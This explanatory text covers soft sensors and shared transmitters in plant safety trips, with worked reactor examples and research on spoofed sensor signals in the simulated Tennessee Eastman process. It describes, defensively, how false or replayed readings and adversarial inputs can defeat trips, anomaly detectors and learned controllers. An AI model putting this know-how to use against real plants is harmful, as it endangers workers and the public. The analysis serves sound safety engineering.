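The x's are the readings, and a program chooses the a's to minimize the squared differences between the estimates and the laboratory results. A neural network has many more coefficients and can represent curved relationships. Both kinds of model learn from the readings, including any errors in them.

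Estimates get worse when a sensor drifts or the raw material changes, so plants correct them periodically. A common method adds an offset to the estimate and updates it after each laboratory result:

new offset = old offset + K × (laboratory result − estimate)

If the estimate was 60 grams per litre and the laboratory measures 62, a K of 0.5 raises the offset by 1 gram per litre. Keeping K below 1 limits the error that a single bad sample can add to the offset.

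*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate correction. A language model read maintenance records and shift logs to judge what had probably changed, such as a sensor's zero point or the load on the plant. The system combined this judgement with delayed laboratory results and adjusted the soft sensor's output within limits. This reduced the average error by more than 20% in tests with major changes in conditions.

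If a drifting transmitter feeds both a soft sensor and a trip, the offset that corrects the soft sensor's estimate can compensate for the drift without fixing the transmitter. Production then carries on normally while the trip point moves. Engineers should therefore treat a steadily growing offset as a reason to check the transmitters that feed the soft sensor.

### A constructed example: cooling a reactor

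This example is invented, and its soft sensor is a formula instead of a trained model. A reaction gives off heat, and cooling water carries the heat away. The water enters at 25°C and must not leave above 45°C, so it may warm by 20 kelvin (K), which is the same as 20 degrees Celsius. Each kilogram of water takes up 4.2 kilojoules per kelvin, which gives

cooling capacity = flow × 4.2 kJ/kg·K × 20 K

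The optimizer makes more product by running the reaction faster, and keeps the heat output at 90% of the estimated capacity. A trip stops the reaction if the water flow falls below 42 kg/s. The soft sensor and the trip use the same flow transmitter.

Suppose the transmitter sticks at 50 kg/s, and a partly blocked strainer then cuts the true flow to 40.

| | Calculated from the reading | True value |
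|---|---|---|
| Water flow | 50 kg/s | 40 kg/s |
| Cooling capacity | 4,200 kW | 3,360 kW |
| Heat from the reaction | 3,780 kW, 90% of capacity | 3,780 kW, 112.5% of capacity |
| Warming of the water | 18 K | 22.5 K |
| Low-flow trip at 42 kg/s | Not needed | Needed, but does not act |

With a correct reading, the optimizer would have cut the heat output to 3,024 kW, and the trip would have stopped the reaction anyway. Instead, the reaction produces more heat than the water can remove within its limit. The warmer water also cools the reactor less. If the reactor heats up as a result, most reactions speed up and release still more heat.

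A separate trip on the outlet temperature, set at 45°C, could catch this. The water's warming depends on the true flow:

3,780 / (40 × 4.2) = 22.5 K

The water therefore leaves at 47.5°C. But if the flow stopped, the water around the outlet thermometer might stay cool while the water next to the reactor boiled. The plant would therefore still need a flow trip or a temperature trip on the reactor itself.

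A second flow transmitter, used only by the trip, would also solve the problem in the table, but it would not cover every error in the optimizer's transmitter. Suppose the true flow is a normal 50 kg/s and the optimizer's transmitter reads 62.5. The estimated capacity is then 5,250 kW, and the optimizer runs the reaction at 90% of that, or 4,725 kW. The water again warms by 22.5 K, but a low-flow trip with a perfect transmitter would not act because the flow is normal. The outlet-temperature trip would still work. The optimizer exceeds the true capacity whenever its flow reading is more than about 11% too high, since 1/0.9 is about 1.11.

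A reading that is too low is safe but reduces production. If the true flow is 50 kg/s and the transmitter reads 45, the optimizer runs the reaction at 3,402 kW instead of 3,780, a loss of 10%. If the transmitter reads 40, the trip shuts down the reactor even though it has plenty of cooling.

An engineer could easily miss the shared transmitter in a safety review, because the optimizer's input list has "cooling capacity" and not the flow transmitter. Clause 11.2.10 of IEC 61511, which covers shared devices, makes no exception for a reading that reaches the control system through a calculation.

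### A calculated flow as the third vote

Suppose the plant adds a second flow transmitter, B, to the original one, A, and wants two-out-of-three voting without buying a third. A soft sensor, C, could calculate the flow from the heat:

flow = heat from the reaction / (4.2 × warming of the water)

If the plant calculates the heat from the amount of raw material fed to the reactor, C gives 3,780 / (4.2 × 22.5) = 40 kg/s. When A sticks at 50, B and C are both below 42 and the trip acts. C is a different kind of measurement here and needs no flow transmitter on the cooling water.

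It also has to be accurate. An error of 5% would raise C from 40 to 42 kg/s and remove the trip's second vote, while an error of 16% in the other direction would produce a false vote at the normal flow of 50 kg/s. The formula also assumes steady temperatures, but a reactor that is heating up keeps part of the heat.

C also depends on the outlet thermometer through the formula. If the thermometer sticks at its normal 43°C, the apparent warming is 18 K and C gives 50 kg/s. If the outlet-temperature trip uses the same thermometer, it fails at the same moment.

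A worse mistake is to take the heat from a value that the control system already calculates as A × 4.2 × warming. Putting this into the formula gives

flow = (A × 4.2 × warming) / (4.2 × warming) = A

The third measurement, C, is then a copy of A. A and C always form a majority, so B can never change the result and the trip depends entirely on A, even though the plant has two transmitters.

A trained model may depend on A only partly. Suppose C gives A a weight w and takes the rest from accurate, unrelated readings. With a true flow of 40 and A stuck at 50, the estimate is

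C = 50w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 10w

C falls below the trip point of 42 only if w is less than 0.2. With a larger weight, one stuck transmitter blocks the trip even though B works. In the earlier example of a controller trained on noisy readings, the more precise instrument received a weight of 0.94, which would put C at 49.4 here.

Removing A from the inputs is not enough if the developers used A's readings as labels. If A read 10 kg/s too high while they collected the data, C learned to output 50 kg/s when the true flow was 40 kg/s. Recalibrating A later doesn't change C.

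Regular corrections can keep the readings of A and C close indefinitely. Suppose A drifts upwards by 0.5 kg/s a month and the plant adjusts C to match A every month. The two never differ by more than about 0.5 kg/s, so a deviation alarm set at 2 kg/s never sounds. After 20 months, both read about 10 kg/s too high.

### Tracing the connections

In their work on measurement credibility, Zong and colleagues warn that two variables may be correlated because of a shared instrument, a derived formula, a chain of soft sensors or a control action. The table applies these four connections to the reactor and adds a fifth, the training data.

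| Connection | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Shared instrument | C uses transmitter A | Input list and wiring drawings |
| Derived formula | C uses a heat value calculated from A | Calculations in the control system |
| Chain of soft sensors | C uses another model's output, and that model uses A | Documentation of each model |
| Control action | C uses the flow set point, which A's reading normally matches | Control diagrams |
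| Training data | A supplied the labels or the corrections | Training and calibration records |

A flow controller keeps A's reading close to the set point, so the two agree almost perfectly in past data. A program that searches for good predictors of the flow will probably choose the set point, which contains no information about the true flow when A drifts.

An engineer can find the first three connections by changing A's value in an offline copy of the software, rerunning every calculation and checking whether C changes. Changing only the model's immediate inputs would miss an earlier formula that uses A. To find errors the model learned during training, which this test also misses, the engineer has to compare C with a measurement that wasn't used to develop the model, such as one from a temporary flowmeter clamped to the outside of the pipe.

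### Experiments with faulty inputs

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of soft sensors. They trained six types of model on nine datasets and corrupted one input at a time with ten kinds of fault, including bias, drift and stuck readings, at 20 levels of severity. One dataset came from the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, where the models estimated a chemical concentration from 33 inputs, giving 6,600 combinations of fault, input and severity for each model.

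The researchers' baseline ignored the sensors and always predicted the average from the training data. Every type of model did worse than this baseline under at least one fault. With so many combinations, one bad result is easy to find, and a model that has one could still be useful for production. But a model that votes in a trip should be judged by its worst result from one broken input.

Ensembles of decision trees were among the most robust models. Special training made one neural network about as robust as the best models, but each method also made it less accurate when all the sensors worked.

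Zong and colleagues used data from a steel plant to measure how bad inputs affected eight neural networks that predicted the temperature of a ladle during preheating. Artificial faults multiplied the average error by 3 to 11, depending on the network.

The researchers then added a step that checks each reading before the network receives it. The step estimates the reading from other variables and, if the difference is unusually large, moves the reading towards the estimate. To set up the step, a language model reads the descriptions of the variables and works out how the plant obtains each one. Across the steel plant data, the penicillin simulation and a mineral-processing task, the step reduced the error under artificial faults by 80.3% on average.

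In the penicillin test, when the researchers chose the comparison variables by correlation alone, without the descriptions, the error under faults roughly doubled, from 0.93 to 1.82 with one network and from 0.66 to 1.27 with another. This supports tracing where a measurement comes from instead of relying on past agreement between measurements, although the method depends on documents that match the plant's actual wiring.

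Like a deviation alarm, the check can also miss an error that shifts many readings together. When the researchers shifted all 22 correctable inputs of the penicillin model together, it did not correct the reading they examined. They designed it this way because a real change in operation also moves many readings at once. A plant also shouldn't send corrected readings to a vote, because each may contain information from the others.

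A model's accuracy with healthy sensors is a poor guide to its accuracy with faulty ones. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) compared forecasting models on four real datasets under eight kinds of fault. For a wind turbine with 65 inputs, two models were slightly more accurate than a third on clean data, but the third had the smallest error when each model was tested under the fault that affected it most. None of the seven methods they tried for making models more robust helped consistently. These models predicted future values, so the evidence for soft sensors is indirect, but developers who choose a soft sensor by its normal accuracy also risk choosing one that does worse when a sensor fails.

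Small, carefully chosen changes to a model's inputs can do much more damage than random errors. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied four neural networks that predict the pressure and flow inside a simulated heat exchanger from 102 inputs. Their normal error was about 1.5%, but changing a single input within its physical range could push it above 20% in more than half of the tests for every network. All the successful single-input changes passed a standard statistical check for outliers.

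The researchers report maximum errors of 37% to 63%, depending on the network. They attribute these to changes in fewer than 1% of the inputs, but in their detailed results no single change caused an error above 40%, so the largest errors evidently required several changes. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded. The result is therefore mainly a warning about attackers, and it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary fault would cause such errors.

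*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) found a similar weakness in a soft sensor for engines. Worst-case changes no larger than the normal noise in its two sensors raised the average relative error from 6.61% to 43.88%. Adding noise to the training data reduced that error only to 33.38%.

### Calculated values under IEC 61511

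IEC 61511 allows calculations in a trip. The 2016 edition requires the safety specification to describe the functional relationship between a trip's inputs and outputs, including any mathematical functions. For example, a trip on the difference between two temperatures has to subtract one from the other.

One note goes further and mentions "analytical redundancy", which means replacing a failed sensor's output with a physical calculation from other sensors. But the note belongs to a clause on when a plant may install less redundant hardware than the standard normally requires. That clause applies only to subsystems without user-programmable devices, and the plant must justify and document the decision. The reactor's heat balance is a physical calculation, but a neural network could hardly be called one.

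A soft sensor that votes must also meet the requirements for the trip. If it runs in the safety system, clause 11.2.2 treats any software that could harm a trip as part of that system, and the software must satisfy the highest safety integrity level it can affect. If it runs in the control system and sends its result to the safety system, the plant must confirm that the correct information arrives and that the transfer doesn't compromise the trip. IEC's guidance on the first edition says a plant can show that safety functions are independent of other software in the safety system by meeting several conditions together. One is that the safety code doesn't depend on any non-safety variables. A trip that relied on an estimate from the control computer would probably not meet that condition.

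The 2016 edition still excludes artificial intelligence from logic solvers that a plant selects for SIL 2 trips on the basis of their operating record. It also excludes "dynamic reconfiguration", which seems to rule out a soft sensor that retrains itself inside such a device. Even if the soft sensor uses a fixed formula, a good record with simple logic may not be relevant to complex calculations, according to the guidance.

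Designers must also consider what the trip should do when a reading is frozen or out of range. They have to check for both faults in the soft sensor's inputs as well as its output. If one of several inputs freezes, the others keep the estimate changing, so a check for a frozen output doesn't detect the fault.

The guidance suggests a better use for most soft sensors. It lists comparing related variables, such as a flow total and the change in a tank's level, as a way to diagnose faulty sensors. In the reactor, the heat balance gives 40 kg/s while transmitter A reads 50, and an alarm on the difference would prompt a technician to check A. A wrong estimate could then cause a false alarm or a missed fault, but it couldn't outvote a working transmitter.

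For automatic protection as well, the plant could let a low calculated flow stop the reaction by itself, while keeping the trip on the real transmitters. An error in the soft sensor might then shut the reactor down unnecessarily, but it could never prevent the transmitters from tripping the reactor.

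## A false sensor signal in a simulated chemical plant

Frozen lines and calibration mistakes are accidents, but someone can also send a system a false sensor value on purpose, which engineers call spoofing. Researchers can't safely try this on a working chemical plant, so many use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that also supplied data for some of the soft-sensor tests. It is a modified model of a real plant in which gases react under pressure to form liquid products. The reactor has to shut down if its pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals (kPa), or 30 bar.

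### Twenty hours to the pressure limit

In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues used a simplified version of the plant with four conventional control loops. The loops rely on three measurements: the production rate, the reactor pressure and the share of one reactant in the purge, the waste gas that leaves through a valve. The pressure normally stays at 2,700 kPa. Purging loses raw material, so the plant costs least to run when the pressure is close to its limit.

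The researchers falsified three measurements, one at a time. When the controller received the lowest value the pressure sensor could report, it closed the purge valve to raise the pressure, and the true pressure passed the 3,000 kPa limit after about 20 hours. False values for the other two measurements disturbed the plant but did not take it to the limit.

Cutting off a signal did much less harm. The controller then kept using the last value it had received, much as if the transmitter had stuck. In 20 runs with the signal missing for 20 hours, the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa.

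### What sharing the transmitter changes

What happens at 3,000 kPa depends on the trip, and the simulator makes a generous assumption about it. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, an August 2026 paper that tests language models on the full plant, explains that the simulator applies the shutdown limits to the true state of the process. In effect, the simulated plant has a perfect trip with its own perfect transmitters. A real trip has to rely on a measurement:

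| Pressure transmitters | Which reading is false (too low) | Controller | High-pressure trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Control only | Raises the pressure | Acts at 3,000 kPa |
| Separate | Trip only | Works normally | Disabled, but not needed yet |
| Separate | Both | Raises the pressure | Does not act |
| Shared | The only one | Raises the pressure | Does not act |

If the controller and the trip have separate transmitters, an intruder has to falsify each signal separately. Falsifying only the controller's signal causes an unplanned shutdown, which is expensive but safe. When they share a transmitter, a single false value both creates the demand on the trip and keeps the trip from acting.

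The effect also depends on where the false value enters. If a shared transmitter's current runs through both systems' input cards, a value falsified inside the control system affects only the controller, and the trip still receives the true pressure. If the trip instead gets its reading from the control system over a data link, the same falsification can reach both.

### An alarm based on a model

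Cárdenas and colleagues also tested a way to detect false readings. A model predicts the pressure from the commands sent to the valves, and at every step k the alarm adds up the differences between the reading and the prediction:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |reading − prediction| − b)

The allowance b is roughly the average difference in normal running, 4.1 kPa for the pressure. It keeps small, harmless differences from building up. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 10,000.

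Suppose the true pressure is 2,700 kPa and the reading is half that. Each step adds 1,350 − 4.1, or about 1,346, so S passes 10,000 at the eighth step. In the simulation the alarm came after about 0.7 hours, while the pressure would have taken about 13 hours to reach the limit. No false alarms occurred in 1,000 runs of 40 hours each.

After an alarm, the system gave the controller the model's prediction in place of the reading. This kept the pressure safe in every case the alarm detected. The researchers then lowered the thresholds to a tenth of their original values to test the effect of a false alarm. The pressure peaked at 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in normal running, so a mistaken response did little harm.

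They still recommend the response only as a stopgap until a person investigates. A prediction based on valve commands can miss a change that the model doesn't include, such as a different raw material. A shared transmitter also makes the investigation more urgent, because the controller has a usable pressure value but the trip still receives the false one. The plant would seem to have recovered while running without a working high-pressure trip.

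The researchers also assumed an intruder who knew the model and the alarm settings. The falsified signal did not trigger the alarm, but the pressure stayed below 3,000 kPa throughout the 20-hour tests. Errors small enough to escape the alarm had little effect, and the reactor responded too slowly for a brief large error to matter. This is reassuring for a slow reactor that starts 300 kPa below its limit, but the researchers warn that many large control systems are less resilient.

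### Faster failures in the full plant

The full Tennessee Eastman model tolerates false signals less well. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, falsified each of the 16 measurements used by the model's control loops. They set each false value to the highest or lowest that the measurement reached in a run with strong natural disturbances but no falsification, so it would have looked plausible on a display. False values for 13 of the 16 measurements could shut the plant down.

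A false low pressure reading took 8 hours to shut down the plant. A false high reactor temperature reading or a false low reading of one feed flow took only about 20 minutes. A false high pressure reading caused no shutdown, but it made the controller purge more gas and raised operating costs.

Sharing the pressure transmitter would matter less in the 20-minute cases. Both ended in high pressure, but the pressure reading was correct, so a pressure trip would act even if the controller used the same transmitter. The plant also has a temperature limit of 175°C. If the controller and a temperature trip shared a transmitter that read too low, the controller would reduce cooling and the trip would fail to respond. In the simulation, a false low temperature reading led to a high-pressure shutdown after 1.8 hours, so a pressure trip with a correct reading would still have protected the reactor.

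A shared pressure transmitter is therefore most dangerous when the pressure reading is false. The false reading produced the slowest of the high-pressure cases, but the extra time helps only if someone has a reason to doubt a display that looks normal.

The two models also differ in which false readings are most harmful. In the simplified plant, extreme values did the most damage. In the full plant, an extreme false pressure had no effect, but a moderate one caused a shutdown. A frozen pressure reading could also shut down the full plant, depending on when it froze. The chance of a shutdown was rather low if the reading stayed frozen for less than 10 hours and rather high beyond 15. A company can't assume its own plant would behave like either model.

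Keeping the reactor further below its pressure limit gives more time to respond but raises the plant's operating cost. Krotofil and Cárdenas cite an earlier estimate that a margin of at least 100 kPa adds 5% to that cost.

### Why β does not give the chance of an attack

The beta factor, β, describes accidental failures. Past counts help predict these because ice, dirt and calibration mistakes keep occurring at a roughly similar rate. Deliberate acts have no comparable rate because they depend on whether someone wants to harm this particular plant and can get access, so ten years without an attack are little help in predicting whether one will happen in the next year.

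β also can't give the chance that a second reading is false once an intruder has falsified the first. If both signals cross a network that the intruder controls, the chance of losing both could be close to 100%. If the second signal travels on its own wires and the intruder can't reach them, it could be close to zero. The answer depends on the plant's wiring and access controls, which an average over accidental failures doesn't describe.

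Cárdenas and colleagues start from the usual formula for expected loss:

expected loss = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance that an intruder compromises sensor i and Lᵢ is the resulting loss. They then assume the same p for every sensor and rank the sensors by L alone. In the simplified plant, the pressure sensor comes first. Sharing it with the trip raises its L further, because the result could be a burst reactor and not just a shutdown.

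Ranking by consequences seems right for a plant with no useful estimate of p. Its engineers can then find and remove any single point of access that would let someone falsify both the control and the trip readings.

### When two-out-of-three voting helps

Voting and median selection work as well against one falsified signal as against one stuck transmitter. The controller works normally and the trip can still act.

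Two signals falsified in the same direction defeat this protection, as two stuck transmitters can. Accidental double failures are rare partly because the second transmitter has to fail before anyone repairs the first, but an intruder can falsify both signals at once.

Three transmitters offer little protection if all their readings can be falsified by one route, such as a common network, a configuration tool that can change every transmitter's range, or a physical influence on a shared tapping. The readings would still agree, so a deviation alarm would not trigger. Buying the transmitters from different makers may not help if all three values travel over the same network.

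### Learned controllers with false measurements

Recent experiments, mostly on electricity grids, show that small false inputs can upset learned controllers. In *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems*, Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui (2026) trained three controllers to keep the frequency steady in a simulated grid with three areas. Each controller received five inputs, two of them from sensors. In one area, the researchers added random errors to the two sensor inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the model's units.

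Control in that area deteriorated severely, and the other two areas were also affected. The false data stopped after 60 seconds, but the disturbance lasted several seconds longer because one of the inputs was a running total of past errors.

After the original 1,000 episodes, or simulated training runs, the researchers retrained the controllers for 100 more with small input errors chosen to do the most harm. The retrained controllers limited the frequency deviations even when all three areas received false data at once. But the tests used random errors of the same size as before, so they don't show how the controllers would handle a large false value. The paper also reports no test of a conventional controller with the same errors, so it doesn't show that learning made the problem worse.

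*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a small independent grid. Subtly false values degraded the learned controller's performance without triggering conventional monitoring, while large false values were more disruptive but easier to detect.

Smith (2025), a doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, used reinforcement learning to train one program to disrupt a modified Tennessee Eastman process and another to defend it. The attacking program usually forced a shutdown in just under three minutes by making the reactor pressure oscillate. The defending program only occasionally kept the plant running longer.

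The three-minute and 20-hour results aren't directly comparable. The disruptive program usually changed set points as well as sensor readings, so its speed doesn't show what false readings alone can do. It also behaved the same way whatever goal Smith gave it, so it may have found a weakness specific to this simulation.

False measurements can also compromise a controller's design. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) studies controllers designed directly from a plant's past records. If someone may have falsified the records of a measurement, no design method that relies on those records alone can guarantee that the measurement will stay within a limit. For example, if the recorded pressures may be false, records showing 2,700 kPa at a certain valve setting could have come from a plant that actually reaches 2,900 kPa at that setting.

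The proof concerns guarantees, so the real plant may well stay within its limits. The paper recommends protected storage for the records of every measurement that has a safety limit. This would be more important with a shared transmitter, because the trip could not correct for the same false pressure during operation.

Tests on the Tennessee Eastman process don't always include false sensor signals. *DEPLOY-RL* (November 2026), a paper on checking learned controllers before use, tests them in this plant with 21 process disturbances, measurement noise and sticking valves. It includes sensor drift only in its other test, on papermaking. A controller could therefore pass the chemical-plant test without receiving a deliberately false pressure reading.

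### Defences against a false pressure reading

The table shows six defences applied to the hardest version of the case, in which the controller and the high-pressure trip share one transmitter. The rest of the trip is assumed to work.

| Defence | False value added in the control system | False value from the transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired trip input | Trip acts | Trip does not act |
| One-way copy to the control system | Trip acts | Trip does not act |
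| Locked transmitter configuration | No help | Blocks false settings |
| Comparison with other quantities | Can warn operators | Can warn operators |
| Anomaly detection | Can warn operators | Can warn operators |
| Mechanical relief valve | Opens | Opens |

A hard-wired input takes the transmitter's signal straight to the logic solver, bypassing the control network. With a one-way copy, the safety system sends the reading to the control system over a link that carries nothing back. Both keep an intruder in the control system from changing what the trip receives, but neither protects the controller, which would still raise the pressure and force a shutdown.

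Locking a transmitter's configuration prevents remote changes to its range or calibration. This has become more important as transmitters have gained features. Krotofil and Cárdenas describe models with several wired and wireless connections and a built-in web server for configuration. Yet plants often leave process sensors out of their cybersecurity programmes, according to Control Global's *False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (2024). Technicians have to remove the lock for some maintenance work, so they need to check that it is back on afterwards.

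Comparing the pressure reading with other quantities can expose a false value wherever it enters. In the simulated plant, the false reading makes the controller shut the purge valve. The purge flow drops while gas keeps entering the reactor, so the pressure reading should not stay low. This mismatch could trigger an alarm, or a separate trip could act on another quantity.

The other measurements have to be ones the intruder cannot tamper with. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, recorded 21 seconds of normal speed readings and replayed them to the operators while the machines ran at destructive speeds. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) concludes that only a monitor with direct physical access to the machines, such as a vibration sensor, could have detected the difference. The alternative sensors that CISA and its partners suggested in their December 2025 guidance would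 need to be similarly independent.

Krotofil and Cárdenas built a check for this kind of replay. It compares the values passing between the process and the controller with those going from the controller to the operators' display. It can detect a change made in between, but not a false value sent by the transmitter itself, because the two sets of values then match.

Anomaly detection can cover many measurements at once, but it has often failed to catch deliberate deception. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four published detectors that learn normal behaviour from a plant's data. Three missed falsified values, in some cases even a constant reading, while the fourth resisted the deception. The researchers explain that a detector should check whether sensors agree with one another and whether each reading changes plausibly over time. One detector they reviewed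 examines each sensor separately, so it can't detect when a reading contradicts the others. Ordinary drift also causes false alarms by changing what counts as normal.

Detectors can do even worse against an attacker that adapts. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which a learned attacker reduced an intrusion detector's success rate from 100% to 0% after about 600 training episodes. A plant would probably notice hundreds of attempts, but it still has good reason to keep its detector's design confidential. Small changes to a soft sensor's inputs also passed a standard check. An anomaly detector is therefore useful as an extra alarm, but having one is a poor reason to omit a separate trip transmitter.

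All these measures protect or check the readings, but a trip can also fail because someone has tampered with the logic solver. The 2017 Triton intrusion targeted the safety controller. *PLCBench* (2026), a study of industrial control security, lists Triton among the attacks showing that compromised control or protection functions can affect physical operations. Separate transmitters don't prevent this kind of failure, because a compromised logic solver could receive the true pressure and still not shut the plant down.

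A mechanical relief valve would still work after such an intrusion, because it needs no transmitter or computer. It has to be large enough for the fastest credible pressure rise. In a reactor, that rise may come from a runaway reaction and be faster than any the feed pipes could cause. The gas also needs somewhere safe to go, and the valve needs regular inspection because it can stick or clog.
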